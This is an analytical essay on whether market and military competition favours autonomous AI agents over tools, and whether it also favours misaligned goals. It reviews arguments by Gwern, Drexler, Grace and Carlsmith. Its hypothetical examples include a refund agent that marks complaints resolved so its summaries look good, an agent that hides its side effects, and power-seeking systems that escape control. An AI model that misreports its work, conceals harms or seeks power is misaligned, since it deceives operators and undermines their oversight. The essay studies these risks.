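# Does Competition Favour Agentic AI Whatever the Training Method, and Does It Also Favour Misalignment?

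## What the argument says and the terms it uses

Competing companies and armed forces have a reason to use artificial intelligence (AI) systems that act on their own, because having people approve each step is slow and expensive. Many writers conclude that such systems will become common, however developers train them. Some also predict that competition will give these systems goals that nobody intended. Evidence for one prediction need not support the other, and much of the dispute is about whether the first leads to the second.

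Two online retailers might buy the same AI model to handle complaints and refunds. At the cautious retailer, the model reads each complaint and drafts a reply, and an employee approves every refund. The hands-off retailer connects the model to its payment system and lets it issue refunds without approval, and a manager looks over a weekly summary. The hands-off retailer answers customers in seconds at any hour and pays fewer people, but it also sends out some refunds that an employee would have stopped. If the savings exceed the cost of those mistakes, it can cut its prices, and the cautious retailer will either lose customers or drop the approvals.

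Three links lead from this case to the general argument:

1. Competition rewards autonomy. Organisations that let AI systems act without approval gain on those that do not, or the slower ones copy them.
2. It does so whatever the training method, that is, whether the system got its abilities from hand-written rules, from prediction of text or from reinforcement learning (training by reward).
3. The agents that result will be misaligned: they will pursue goals that their operators or society did not intend.

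The first two links make up the *prevalence claim*, that competition will make agents common and influential. The third is the *misalignment claim*.

The retailers illustrate only the prevalence claim, and only for trades that can tolerate a model's mistakes. A wrong dose in a hospital does more harm than a wrong refund in a shop, so the benefit of dropping approvals will differ between trades. Neither retailer needs to know how the developer trained the model, because both can judge it by its price and how well it works. Training could still matter indirectly. If a method produced only models too erratic to run unsupervised, the hands-off retailer would have no suitable model to buy.

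### Agents, tools, autonomy and goals

The word "agent" has no standard definition, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in their survey *Defining AI Agents*. They quote OpenAI, which defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic, which defines them as "systems where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage" (LLMs are large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT). OpenAI's definition emphasises independence from the user, while Anthropic's emphasises the model's choice of its own steps. A model that plans its own work but waits for approval before each step fits Anthropic's definition more easily than OpenAI's.

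When asking about competition, it is useful to distinguish AI systems that act from those that advise. An *agent* is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a human deciding each step. The hands-off retailer's refund system is an agent. A *tool* returns information or a proposed plan and leaves the action to a human. The cautious retailer uses the same model as a tool.

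Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out this distinction between tools and agents in 2012, in a critique that readers of the forum LessWrong discussed as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. He described two programs that both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including the likely consequences of A and the other actions that scored well, while the agent executes A. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one, but leaves the driver to follow it or change the settings. Since the programs differ only in their last step, a programmer who can separate calculation from execution can build either. Karnofsky found this reassuring because it meant that developers could run most software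 as a tool. One commenter on the forum drew the opposite conclusion, that anyone who has the technology for a tool also has the technology for an agent, and that demand for agents will persist.

*Autonomy* is how much a system does without human approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) divides it into five levels according to the user's role. The paper illustrates them with a user who wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, its software and the request stay the same, and only the division of labour changes. At the lowest level, the user plans the work, and the agent suggests search queries and summarises reports when asked. At the middle level, the agent draws up the plan and does the reading, but consults the user on which lines of research to follow. At the highest level, the user only observes.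 The paper therefore treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A simple program that runs calculations in the background all day unsupervised has more autonomy than a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action.

*Goal-directedness* is the tendency to bring about an outcome across varied circumstances. It ranges from narrow habits to consistent maximisation. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) illustrates this range with a thermostat. An ordinary thermostat switches the heating on and off. A better one might also open and close the windows. A much more goal-directed system would keep the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. All of these devices could run for years without anyone's approval, so they may be equally autonomous despite differing greatly in goal-directedness.

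This difference limits what the retailer example can show. Competition between the retailers discourages them from requiring approvals, which affects how autonomous their systems are. Predictions of catastrophe usually assume strong goal-directedness, because a system that will use any effective means to its goal has a reason to want control over almost everything. Grace doubts that economic pressure favours that kind of goal-directedness. Karnofsky's definition blurs the difference because it makes every agent a maximiser of some parameter, although a refund system that follows a few dozen learned habits is also an agent.

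### Disobedience, and obedience that does harm

The *operator* is the person or organisation that deploys an AI system and gives it its task. Suppose the manager at the hands-off retailer tells the agent to reduce the cost of refunds. The agent might mark complaints as resolved without dealing with them, which makes the Friday summary look excellent. The manager didn't want this, so the agent is misaligned with its operator. Suppose instead that the manager wants to wear customers down, and the agent sends them from form to form until they give up. The agent is then doing what its operator intended, but it harms the customers.

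The wide form of the misalignment claim covers both stories, because it includes goals that operators did not intend as well as goals that society did not intend. But market pressure affects the two cases differently. A retailer that discovers the false summaries has good reason to replace the agent. If an agent wears customers down profitably, the pressure to replace it has to come from customers, courts or regulators. Grace makes the general point that even if buyers settle on a moderate degree of agency, it will probably exceed what is best for society, because some of the side effects fall on other people. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry insists on distinguishing these harms from a loss of control. When people breed AI systems to produce addictive content or to attack, Boudry attributes the damage to human intentions, as with tobacco companies that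 design cigarettes to be addictive.

One objective can produce both failures in turn. In Grace's summary of the usual case for AI risk, an advanced system whose sole objective is to maximise company revenue might profit the company for a time, then gather enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm society. The operator would have no complaint early on, but might be unable to stop the system later.

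### Selection and its three conditions

Writers on both sides borrow their reasoning from evolutionary biology. A *selection pressure* exists when people or processes systematically keep, copy or buy some variants more than others because of a trait. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced evolution by natural selection to three principles and showed that they require few assumptions. Individuals differ (variation), some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others (differential fitness), and offspring resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce (heredity, which writers on AI often call retention). While all three hold, the population changes.

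Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so it can be cultural or genetic. He also did not require resources to be scarce. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they need still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. The same would apply in a booming market, where cautious firms can grow every year and still lose market share.

Lewontin's arithmetic for a simple case, competition between two types of pollen, shows roughly how fast selection can work. If the better type fertilises m times as many ovules as the worse, the frequency of the worse type falls from p₀ to pₜ = p₀m⁻ᵗ after t generations. In one plant he cites, m is 2.7, and the worse type becomes ten times rarer in 2.3 generations. With an advantage of 10 per cent (m = 1.1), the same drop would take about 24 generations. That many generations would take a long time in trees, but might take only an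 afternoon in software that copies itself or that an operator copies automatically.

Lewontin also noted that the principles apply at any level, from molecules to species. In the debate about AI, three levels matter.

| Condition | Competing organisations | Competing products | Competing copies or configurations of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Firms differ in how many approvals they demand | AI products differ in price, ability and default permissions | Copies differ in their standing instructions, software or further training |
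| Retention | Firms keep their routines, and rivals imitate them | Developers build each version on the last one | Operators reuse instructions or model files, with or without changes |
| Differential fitness | Firms with some routines grow while others shrink or close | Some products win buyers and others lose them | Operators run more copies of some configurations and delete others |

The retailers compete as organisations, and the model they both bought has already outcompeted other products. The experiment in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) is a clean case of competition among configurations. It used populations of twenty agents, all running the same model on arithmetic problems and differing only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any task. Agents earned currency for answering, and each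 market had its own rule for fines or charges. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with one whose prompt was an altered copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The alterations supplied variation, the copying supplied retention and the bankruptcies supplied differential fitness. No agent received the payment rule or any feedback, yet in the market that fined wrong answers, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent over 25 rounds.

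Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a comparison that removed only differential fitness, in which they discarded two agents at random each round and copied prompts from random survivors. Accuracy ended at 67 per cent, significantly lower than in the market, and its rise varied too much across runs to rule out chance. Rewriting prompts might favour certain traits by itself, and without this comparison an observer could mistake that bias for the effect of competition.

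Similar selection happens inside AI laboratories, such as when a developer tests ten candidate models and releases the one that scores best. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) lists evaluation-guided selection among candidate models or agents as the AI counterpart of differential reproductive success in biology.

Selection can favour a trait at one level and work against it at another. Lewontin describes a fungus in which a mutant particle reproduces faster than the normal kind within the cell, while organisms that carry only the mutant die. Similarly, if a firm's managers kept renewing the AI configurations that flattered them, flattery could spread inside the firm while the firm lost ground to its rivals. A claim that competition favours some trait is therefore incomplete without the level at which it applies.

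It is also incomplete unless we specify who or what does the selecting. Lewontin's conditions apply to dog breeding as well as to the evolution of wolves. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, call them minimal criteria, which populations satisfy to varying degrees, and reserve the word *domestication* for selection in which humans decide which variants reproduce. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, make nearly the same distinction between "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments. It is fairly easy to show that AI meets the three conditions, but they do not by themselves determine which traits will spread, which is a harder question.

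### Origins and positions

The evolutionary version of the argument is almost as old as Darwin's theory. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, under the name Cellarius, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in the Press of Christchurch, New Zealand. He warned that people were daily giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power" and would end as the inferior race. But he also wrote that "subservience to the use of man" had played the role among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants, which is close to what Boudry and Friederich now call domestication. The proposal that advanced AI could stay a tool dates from Karnofsky's 2011 exchange with the investor Jaan Tallinn and his 2012 critique. By then he had already faced the objection that people would build agents to outrace their rivals. He answered that anyone who did so would be ignoring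 ordinary caution out of greed, and that the remedy was security against such people.

The current debate has four positions. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools in markets and in war. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, and Grace give reasons to expect that most demand will be for specialised services and systems with only weak goals. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that competition will select for selfish agents as well as capable ones. Boudry and Friederich argue that developers and buyers can select for obedience even in a ruthless market, and that the serious danger is AI systems that reproduce without human supervision.

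## The case that competition favours agents, however they are trained

Gwern starts from what people want when they buy an AI system. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, but many of its users would rather be driven than get good directions. Investors want profits, and if a price will hold for only a few microseconds, a person can't read a tip about it in time to act. A drone that reports where an enemy was an hour ago does little for an air force. In each case the tool leaves a person to finish the job, so a seller whose system also finishes it has a better product. The retailers' customers likewise want their refunds, and a well-drafted reply is worth little to them until someone approves it.

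Gwern grants that regulation, odd situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there." On this view, competition always pushes towards agents but can be outweighed, so it matters how strong that pressure is.

### How an approval becomes a bottleneck

Its strength depends partly on how much of the work consists of waiting for a person. Gwern uses Amdahl's law, a rule about parallel processors that dates from 1967. Suppose nothing can speed up a fraction f of a job, while the rest becomes s times faster. The whole job then becomes

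1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

times faster. However large s grows, the result stays below 1/f. *AI's most important number has never been measured*, an essay on LessWrong, applies the rule to professional work: if a quarter of the job stays as it was, AI can make the whole at most four times faster.

Now suppose an AI system works on a job for 54 minutes and a person then checks it for 6. Dropping the check would cut the job from 60 minutes to 54, a speed-up of 1.11 times, which many managers would not think worth the risk. Then a new model does the AI's part 50 times faster, in 1.08 minutes. The check still takes 6 minutes, so dropping it now cuts the job from 7.08 minutes to 1.08, a speed-up of about 6.6 times.

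| Speed of the AI | AI's time (minutes) | Job with the check (minutes) | Gain from dropping the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 54 | 60 | 1.11 times |
| 10 times faster | 5.4 | 11.4 | 2.1 times |
| 50 times faster | 1.08 | 7.08 | 6.6 times |
| 500 times faster | 0.108 | 6.108 | 57 times |

A firm that keeps the human check can never do this job more than ten times faster than it does today, however good the AI becomes. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, no improvement to the algorithm can make the system more than twice as fast, and a rival without an overseer will get to the trade first. Gwern is therefore not very surprised by the Knight Capital debacle, in which a trading firm's losses mounted before its staff could step in.

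This arithmetic covers how long one job takes, not how many jobs a firm can finish. A retailer with a backlog can reduce delays by hiring more reviewers, though this raises its wage costs. It can also check only one refund in ten, which cuts the average checking time per refund to 36 seconds. Dropping the remaining checks would then make the fast system only about 1.6 times faster. But a system with sampled checks is already much closer to an agent, because nine refunds in ten go out without approval.

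Some human work is also harder to remove than approval steps. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a task as a set of small decisions, some of which the agent's prior knowledge does not cover. In the model, those decisions need human judgement and limit the speed of the whole task, as Amdahl's law predicts. A firm that dismisses the person who makes them loses judgement that the task needs. The pressure to remove people is therefore strongest where they mostly confirm what the AI would have done anyway.

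### When a check is worth its cost

Buyers also care about mistakes. Let p be the chance that the AI makes a mistake on a job, d the chance that the reviewer catches it, and L the loss that it would otherwise cause. Let C be the cost of the check, which includes the reviewer's wages and the cost of the delay. The check is worth keeping while

p × d × L > C.

Suppose the six-minute check costs $3 in wages, the delay costs nothing, the AI gets 2 per cent of cases wrong and the reviewer catches four mistakes in five. The check then saves money only if the average mistake would cost more than $187.50. Most shops would drop it for refunds, but no hospital would drop it for drug doses. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.2 per cent, the break-even loss rises to $1,875, and many more trades would save money by dropping the check.

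Faster AI raises C, since each minute of waiting holds up more work, and more reliable AI lowers p. Both changes weaken the case for the check. But L can rise, which strengthens it. An organisation that comes to trust a system may give it more important jobs, and a fault shared by thousands of copies can turn one mistake into thousands. Gwern lists such correlated failures, for instance an enemy hacking a whole fleet of drones, among the things that could hold agents back. However, the operator will tend to count only the part of L it expects to bear itself.

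Gwern argues that people who oversee good automation lose the skill to correct it, like drivers who follow their satnav, so d falls until the check is a formality. A reviewer can even do more harm than good. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, weaker players were doing well by choosing among the program's suggestions. Gwern says that around 2007 human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games, and today the humans mostly prepare openings.

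Gwern makes the same case about airline pilots, arguing that human error now causes most accidents. This evidence is weaker because accident statistics count the crashes that pilots caused but not the ones they prevented. Chess is a clean case partly because everyone agrees on what counts as winning, whereas a person who reviews refunds may also know things about what the firm wants that nobody has told the AI.

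### Agents as better learners

The argument so far has treated the agent as no more intelligent than the tool. Gwern gives more weight to a second argument, that agents will also be better at learning and inference because they can choose their data and how to use their computation.

Some examples are much more informative than others. Suppose a system has to find the temperature above which a component fails, and each test shows only whether the component survived. If the test temperatures are random, the system needs roughly a thousand tests to locate the threshold to within a thousandth of the range. If it chooses the temperatures, it can test the midpoint, discard half the range and repeat, so ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Gwern cites the general form of this result for a toy problem, in which choosing the examples reduces the number needed from the order of 1/ε to the order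 of log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error.

Some skills hardly appear in data that the learner did not choose. A record of a robot arm's random movements would probably contain no successful grips, since a grip takes many well-judged movements in a row. An agent can instead try its best guess, see the result and try again from there. Gwern also points to AlphaGo, the Go program that reached professional strength by predicting human moves and became superhuman by playing against itself.

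The essay then extends the idea to choices inside a neural network, such as which parts of an input to focus on, how long to compute and which examples to train on. Most of these cases come from the machine learning of the 2010s, but the view behind them is current. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, describes agency as a core part of how AI systems can become more intelligent, and lists game-playing, piloting vehicles and writing programs as areas where systems learned by acting.

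The internal choices are weak evidence about competition. A network that picks out the important words in a complaint and hands a draft to an employee is still a tool. Learning by acting on the outside world is better evidence, but it can happen before anyone buys the product. AlphaGo learned by playing on a simulated board, and the finished system could have advised a human player. Much of the evidence also comes from reinforcement learning, which limits how far it applies to other training methods.

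The argument is more convincing where a system's output changes what happens next. YouTube used to recommend videos by predicting what a user would watch next, without considering how each recommendation affected later viewing. It then switched to a reinforcement-learning method that took those effects into account. According to a talk that Gwern quotes, this was the site's largest single launch improvement in two years, and the lead author said the new system could lead users "toward a different state".

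### Can an agent always do what a tool does?

Gwern also offers a proof and calls it trivial. An agent can act as a tool by doing nothing except communicate, so every strategy open to a tool is also open to an agent. The agent's best strategy must therefore be at least as good as the tool's, and it is better where other actions would help.

The inequality is correct, but it allows a tie, as Gwern acknowledges. It also compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, while buyers have to choose between the systems that training produced, and a larger set of strategies is harder to search. Gwern explicitly assumes that the agent has enough data to learn to stop acting where action does not help, and that it looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. Mistakes made while learning this do little harm in a video game, but a refund agent might learn when not to pay by making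 bad payments, and a hospital cannot let a system learn when not to act by experimenting on its patients.

Operators can avoid that problem by imposing the restraint themselves. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, so a retailer can deny a capable agent access to the payment system. This preserves the claim about ability, since the owner of the best agent can then use it as an equally clever tool. But it doesn't support the claim that competition favours agents, because the retailer now has both options and needs some other reason, such as the cost of approvals, to prefer the agent.

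The proof also assumes that extra options have no drawbacks. A bank may value a system because it *cannot* move money, whatever a fraudster types into it. If the system could move money but had learned not to, the bank would have to test, insure and monitor it.

*Tools want to become agents*, another post from the LessWrong community, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources at hand. Those resources include the AI itself, perhaps the most effective of them, so the best plan may well be to let the AI carry out the work. The user can refuse, but the user's rivals are likely to be getting similar advice, and some of them will take it.

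### Whether people with tools can keep up

In *Why agents are powerful*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2022) thinks that people will not keep up with agents even as tools improve, because "AGI agents can use the AI tools too." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) If both have the same tools, the outcome depends on whether the agent or the person does the remaining work better, and Kokotajlo expects AI eventually to do whatever the person was doing, faster and better. He compares this to riding in vehicles. The rider of a dirt bike helps to steer by shifting their weight, but passengers in more powerful vehicles only add weight.

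This argument rests on a theory of agency as a feedback loop. An agent gathers knowledge, money and other resources, uses them to plan better, and so gathers more. Small advantages then compound, as in Lewontin's pollen example and when the Omicron variant of the coronavirus quickly overtook Delta. Kokotajlo calls the theory "a beta version at best". He says it is an empirical claim for which he has analogies and intuitions but no proof or decisive study.

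The passenger argument is close to true by definition once AI does everything better. The practical question is how long that takes in each line of work, and chess suggests it could be years. A computer beat the world champion in a match in 1997, and by Gwern's account people were still improving on the programs' play well into the next decade. Some human contributions also don't depend on skill, so an AI can't supply them just by becoming more capable. A doctor's signature makes a particular person answerable for a prescription, and a customer's approval of a purchase is evidence that the customer wants it.

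Even if Kokotajlo is right, his argument establishes only the prevalence claim. The winning agents could still be pursuing what people want. He adds that unaligned agents might then outcompete aligned ones, as drones without cockpits might outcompete aircraft that still carry a pilot, but he hopes people will never let competition become that fierce.

### Carlsmith's incentives premise

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) asks about a more specific kind of system, which he calls an APS system (advanced, planning, strategically aware). An APS system outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science or military strategy. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world, and it has *strategic awareness*, meaning that this model covers the effects of gaining or losing power over people. The refund agent falls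 far short of this description.

He expects strong incentives to build them mainly because they would be useful. Designing an experiment or running a company means choosing actions for their likely results, often in new situations that leave little room for trial and error. Anyone who wants AI to pursue business, military or political aims will want it to understand who can do what to whom. He also expects human participants to become "a greater and greater drag" as AI gets faster, which is the bottleneck argument again.

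There are two further reasons to expect AI systems with planning and strategic awareness, even if nobody wants these abilities for their own sake. The cheapest way to automate many tasks may be to train one general planner and adapt it to each of them. The abilities may also emerge unintentionally in systems that developers optimise hard for something else, such as predicting text. Carlsmith counts both as incentives to build systems with these abilities. In his analogy, if people will pay for tables and flammable wood is the only material, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though every buyer would accept a fireproof one.

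Carlsmith put the probability of strong incentives at 80 per cent, assuming APS systems become feasible by 2070. The remaining 20 per cent came mainly from the possibility that collections of specialised systems would do the work, and from his distrust of the intuition that a task obviously requires a particular ability.

Carlsmith also considered whether APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways once deployed will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy. In 2021 he put the chance of this at only 40 per cent, assuming strong incentives to build APS systems. So he thought it more likely than not that alignment would not be this hard, even with those incentives. Assuming APS systems are feasible, he put the chance of both strong incentives and this difficulty at 32 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate of catastrophe from about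 5 per cent to more than 10 per cent, without giving new figures for the separate premises.

The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. Carlsmith reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). The panel gave the premise about incentives a 90 per cent probability, the highest of the six, and the premise about alignment difficulty 58 per cent. Yet it put the overall risk at 1 per cent, largely because it doubted that failures would grow into a loss of human control. These figures are only opinions, but they show that people can accept the case for agents almost entirely and still think the overall risk is low.

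Developers' statements already show the incentives to build ordinary agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes AI laboratories' work on agents to user demand and investor enthusiasm. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicting in January 2025 that agents might "join the workforce" that year.

### Rivalry outside markets

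The bottleneck arithmetic doesn't depend on money, so it applies to any contest in which speed matters. In air combat, C includes the chance of being shot down while an operator decides, and L includes attacks on civilians or on one's own side. Gwern argues that the United States Air Force struggled to recruit enough drone pilots, and that operational pressure was reducing human control to rubber-stamping. The mechanism is the same as for the retailers, though whether armed forces have given up such decisions is a question of fact.

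War selects more slowly than a market. A retailer can see every month whether it is losing customers, but an army may go decades without fighting an equal, so defeat seldom removes cautious armies. Most of the pressure must come from anticipation. Each side adopts what it expects the other to adopt and copies what seemed to work in other countries' wars, and it may be wrong about either.

Carlsmith describes how a developer or state that would take more care if its lead were secure may take less for fear of losing its place. Its rivals then have the same reason to cut corners, until each of them accepts more risk or drops out. To show how hard it would be to abstain, he imagines genetically engineered chimpanzees, cleverer than people, that will design vaccines, business plans or military strategies in return for food and entertainment. Some people would use them despite the danger, and those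 who refused would lose Senate races and fall behind commercial and military rivals.

The number of rivals also matters, because only one has to use an agent to start the process. If each of twenty organisations independently had a 10 per cent chance of handing a decision to an agent, the chance that at least one would do so would be 88 per cent. Gwern also relies on this point, arguing that people differ and some will choose agents whatever the rest prefer.

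Carlsmith warns against assuming that real competition will turn out as it does in such models. Drug companies gain a great deal from being first, yet they have not raced to the bottom on safety, possibly because market forces, regulation and legal liability set a high enough minimum standard. The hands-off retailer faces all three. Two hostile armies have no common regulator and no court that either can rely on, so any minimum standard of caution would have to come from treaties or from each side's fear of its own weapons.

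## The case that competition favours tools and narrow agents

Drexler also expects speed to favour direct AI control in missile guidance and financial trading, but he disputes that competition calls for a single, general agent with its own goals. Customers want results such as a translated contract, a refund or a new drug. If a collection of narrower systems can supply all of these, a general agent has to offer something more, and Drexler doubts that it can.

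### General ability without a general agent

Drexler calls his alternative *comprehensive AI services*. Each service performs some task for a user, and none needs every ability, since a system that drives cars doesn't have to prove theorems. People keep wanting new things, so a fixed set of services would fall short of general intelligence. But developing a new service is also a task, which involves defining its purpose, then designing, training, testing and improving it. AI can take over these steps one at a time, and once it can do them all, the collection can extend itself to new kinds of work. By "comprehensive" Drexler means what others mean by "general", so anyone who thinks an AGI could do more must show that such a collection is impossible.

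The hands-off retailer could buy one agent and tell it to look after the customers, or it could assemble separate services that sort complaints, look for fraud, pay refunds up to $200 and write to customers. When it starts selling in Brazil, a development service could build and test a Portuguese version. The retailer's engineers could test the fraud detector by itself, replace it without changing the other services, or have another supplier's system check it for errors. No component would have the job of improving itself or setting the shop's goals.

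The refund service is still an agent, though a narrow one. Drexler allows for this, since he treats agents as one class of product among others. His model therefore does little to weaken the bottleneck argument. A firm could remove every approval from a bounded task without owning anything like a general agent.

He also argues that selection favours components that do only their task. A component that uses computing power on anything else will be slower or more expensive than a rival that doesn't, and developers will tend to remove the waste. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* gives the example of a superhuman Google Translate that handles hundreds of languages and complicated puns, but "in the end, it would just be a translation app". *The Resource Frame* points out that biological evolution selects whole organisms, which must survive to reproduce. Developers, by contrast, copy a translation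 model because it translates well, whether or not it tends to preserve itself.

This pressure keeps systems on their tasks, but the tasks may be harmful. Drexler warns that competition for market share could produce "perversely seductive" products, much as it already rewards news that spreads whether or not it is true.

### Decisions that can wait

Drexler expects people to keep control of strategy even where they give up control of tactics. A missile defence system has seconds to respond, but a government can spend months deciding what to defend. Slow decisions can also authorise fast actions, as in American nuclear strategy, which took decades to plan but provides for an immediate counterstrike. An AI system that can make an excellent decision can also list several excellent options, so a person in a hurry could choose one quickly. In the terms used earlier for human checks, the burden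 of checking strategic decisions, C, is small and the possible loss, L, is very large.

The chance that the person catches a mistake, d, is less certain. If an executive always picks the option at the top of the list, the AI is in effect deciding. Drexler suggests having competing systems criticise one another's proposals, but this helps only if the executive can follow the disagreement. The boundary could also move, because some decisions that used to wait a week would become tactical if rivals' AI systems changed prices and products every hour.

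### An agent told to make money

Critics of Drexler raise the harder case of owners who want only more money, not a particular product such as a translation or a drug, and would pay a lot for an agent that needed no other instruction. Services could do the productive work, but someone would still have to think of a business, choose the services and decide when to give up, and the agent would do all of that for its owner. Even the sympathetic guide *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* notes that he says little about when people would want agents.

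Drexler acknowledges the demand for agents. He names "money-maximizers" as a particularly difficult problem and thinks people will probably build AGI agents unless someone actively prevents it. He hopes these agents will arrive in a world that already has very capable AI services for advice and security.

The objection shows that general agents can offer compelling value, since the owner's attention is worth money. It is less clear that they would outcompete narrower systems. An agent without limits might make money through fraud or theft, and its owner may be liable. The owner could add a budget, a list of permitted trades and a monthly review, but the agent would then be close to a bounded service. An unlimited agent has the clearest advantage where profit depends on being the first to exploit something others have overlooked. In ordinary business, a few limits might reduce profits only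 slightly.

The case also shows how small the difference between Drexler's services and agents can become. His services include one that coordinates all the others and gives the user a seamless interface, much as an obedient AGI agent would. A user could tell that interface to make money. Drexler accepts that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. The remaining difference is in how the system is built, such as whether developers can test the components separately and whether each task has limits.

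### Weak pseudo-agents

Grace argues that even if general ability doesn't come in separate pieces, a single system might pursue goals in a way that threatens nobody. The worrying kind of goal-directed system is a *utility maximiser*, which always takes the action that scores best on one consistent ranking of outcomes. Exact maximisation needs more computation than any physical system can perform, so real goal-directed systems, including people, are at most *pseudo-agents*, which push towards goals without being maximisers. *Weak pseudo-agents* make some outcome much more likely while acting even less like maximisers than humans do. For instance, they might not look for new ways to reach the outcome or modify themselves to pursue it more consistently.

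Grace's example is a machine that tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules. If its body is in the hallway, it moves north. If it is in the kitchen with its hands by its legs, it raises them to its waist. Together, the rules give every part of the machine a direction to move in from any position. With enough well-chosen rules, the machine tidies the house wherever it starts.

If a child keeps scattering toys, a strong maximiser of tidiness would have a reason to lock the playroom, or to stop its owner from switching it off. The rule-following machine picks up the toys again, because none of its rules connect children with mess. It is also under no pressure to become a better maximiser, since no rule leads it to reconsider its design. But the same limits make it a worse product, since the hallway rule may send it into a wall if the family moves house.

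Nobody could write all these rules by hand for a real house, but training might produce something similar. In 2022 Grace guessed that the machine learning of the time produced systems more like the rule-follower than the maximiser. Grace also imagines an economy full of more sophisticated pseudo-agents. One of them runs Walmart for profit, planning and forecasting as a person in that job would. It doesn't build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because its designers gave it no such pattern of behaviour.

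### Where buyers would stop

People pay for goal-directed systems because they work out for themselves how to reach an objective. A maximiser would do more of this work than a weak pseudo-agent. But if a slightly wrong goal can lead a maximiser to cause a catastrophe, it should also cause many smaller problems, which would put buyers off. Grace concludes that the most profitable degree of goal-directedness is probably well short of maximisation.

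Invented figures for three versions of the retailer's refund agent, in thousands of dollars a month, show how this could work:

| Version | Value to the retailer | Side effects the retailer pays for | Harm to others | Retailer's net gain | Society's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows learned habits | 40 | 5 | 2 | 35 | 33 |
| Makes plans within the refund rules | 70 | 15 | 30 | 55 | 25 |
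| Cuts refund costs by any means | 85 | 40 | 60 | 45 | −15 |

The retailer buys the second version. It rejects the third because the side effects would cost it more than the extra work is worth. The first would be best for society, but the retailer ignores the harm to other people. Grace expects the market to produce more agency than is best for society, but sees no reason to expect a very high degree of it.

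The retailer also has to notice the side effects. If it sees only 5 of the 40 that the third version's side effects cost, that version appears to be worth 80 and easily beats the others. An agent that cuts costs by any means might well hide its side effects.

Grace offers anecdotal evidence that managers often prefer employees who follow rules predictably to those who advance the company in unforeseen ways. This is probably truer of clerks than of founders and salespeople, whom firms often pay by results.

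Grace's other objection is that a pressure towards goal-directedness isn't enough to predict disaster. We would also need to estimate how far the pressure will move real systems in the time available, and how much goal-directedness is dangerous. Nobody knows where the danger begins between a rock, which is safe, and a perfect maximiser, which might not be.

Grace applies this to *coherence arguments*, which hold that a system with inconsistent preferences has a reason to make them consistent. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. To resolve a conflict between oranges and pears, it lowers its value for oranges to match pears. It now prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular. Grace suspects that most such corrections would work better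 than this one, but a system under pressure to become consistent still may not end up maximising anything sensible.

### The reply about difficult objectives

A published reply to Grace sets aside whether a system maximises anything and calls it goal-directed if it fairly reliably ensures that some objective is achieved. The reply argues that economic pressure clearly favours such systems, since people want to use them to achieve things.

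The critics think the danger comes from the difficulty of the objectives. A weak pseudo-agent might drive a car across town safely. But nobody knows how to prevent all disease, so a system that succeeded would have to find new methods, and the critics expect most of those to include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition also makes objectives harder over time. Once one party uses a powerful AI system to place election advertisements, the other has to beat an opponent that has one.

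The critics are right that buyers want results, and rigid rules are a poor model of a system that does demanding work. But whether a new route to a result is dangerous depends on the kind of objective as well as its difficulty. An AI system that proves a theorem nobody else could prove has found a new route, yet no step of the proof involves acquiring money or influence. Similarly, Drexler would have specialised systems propose and test ideas in medical research while people oversee investment and clinical use. Elections are harder to make safe in this way, because winning one consists of changing people's minds.

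Reliability also has to include control. Cars have become much more powerful and also safer, because buyers wanted power that they could direct.

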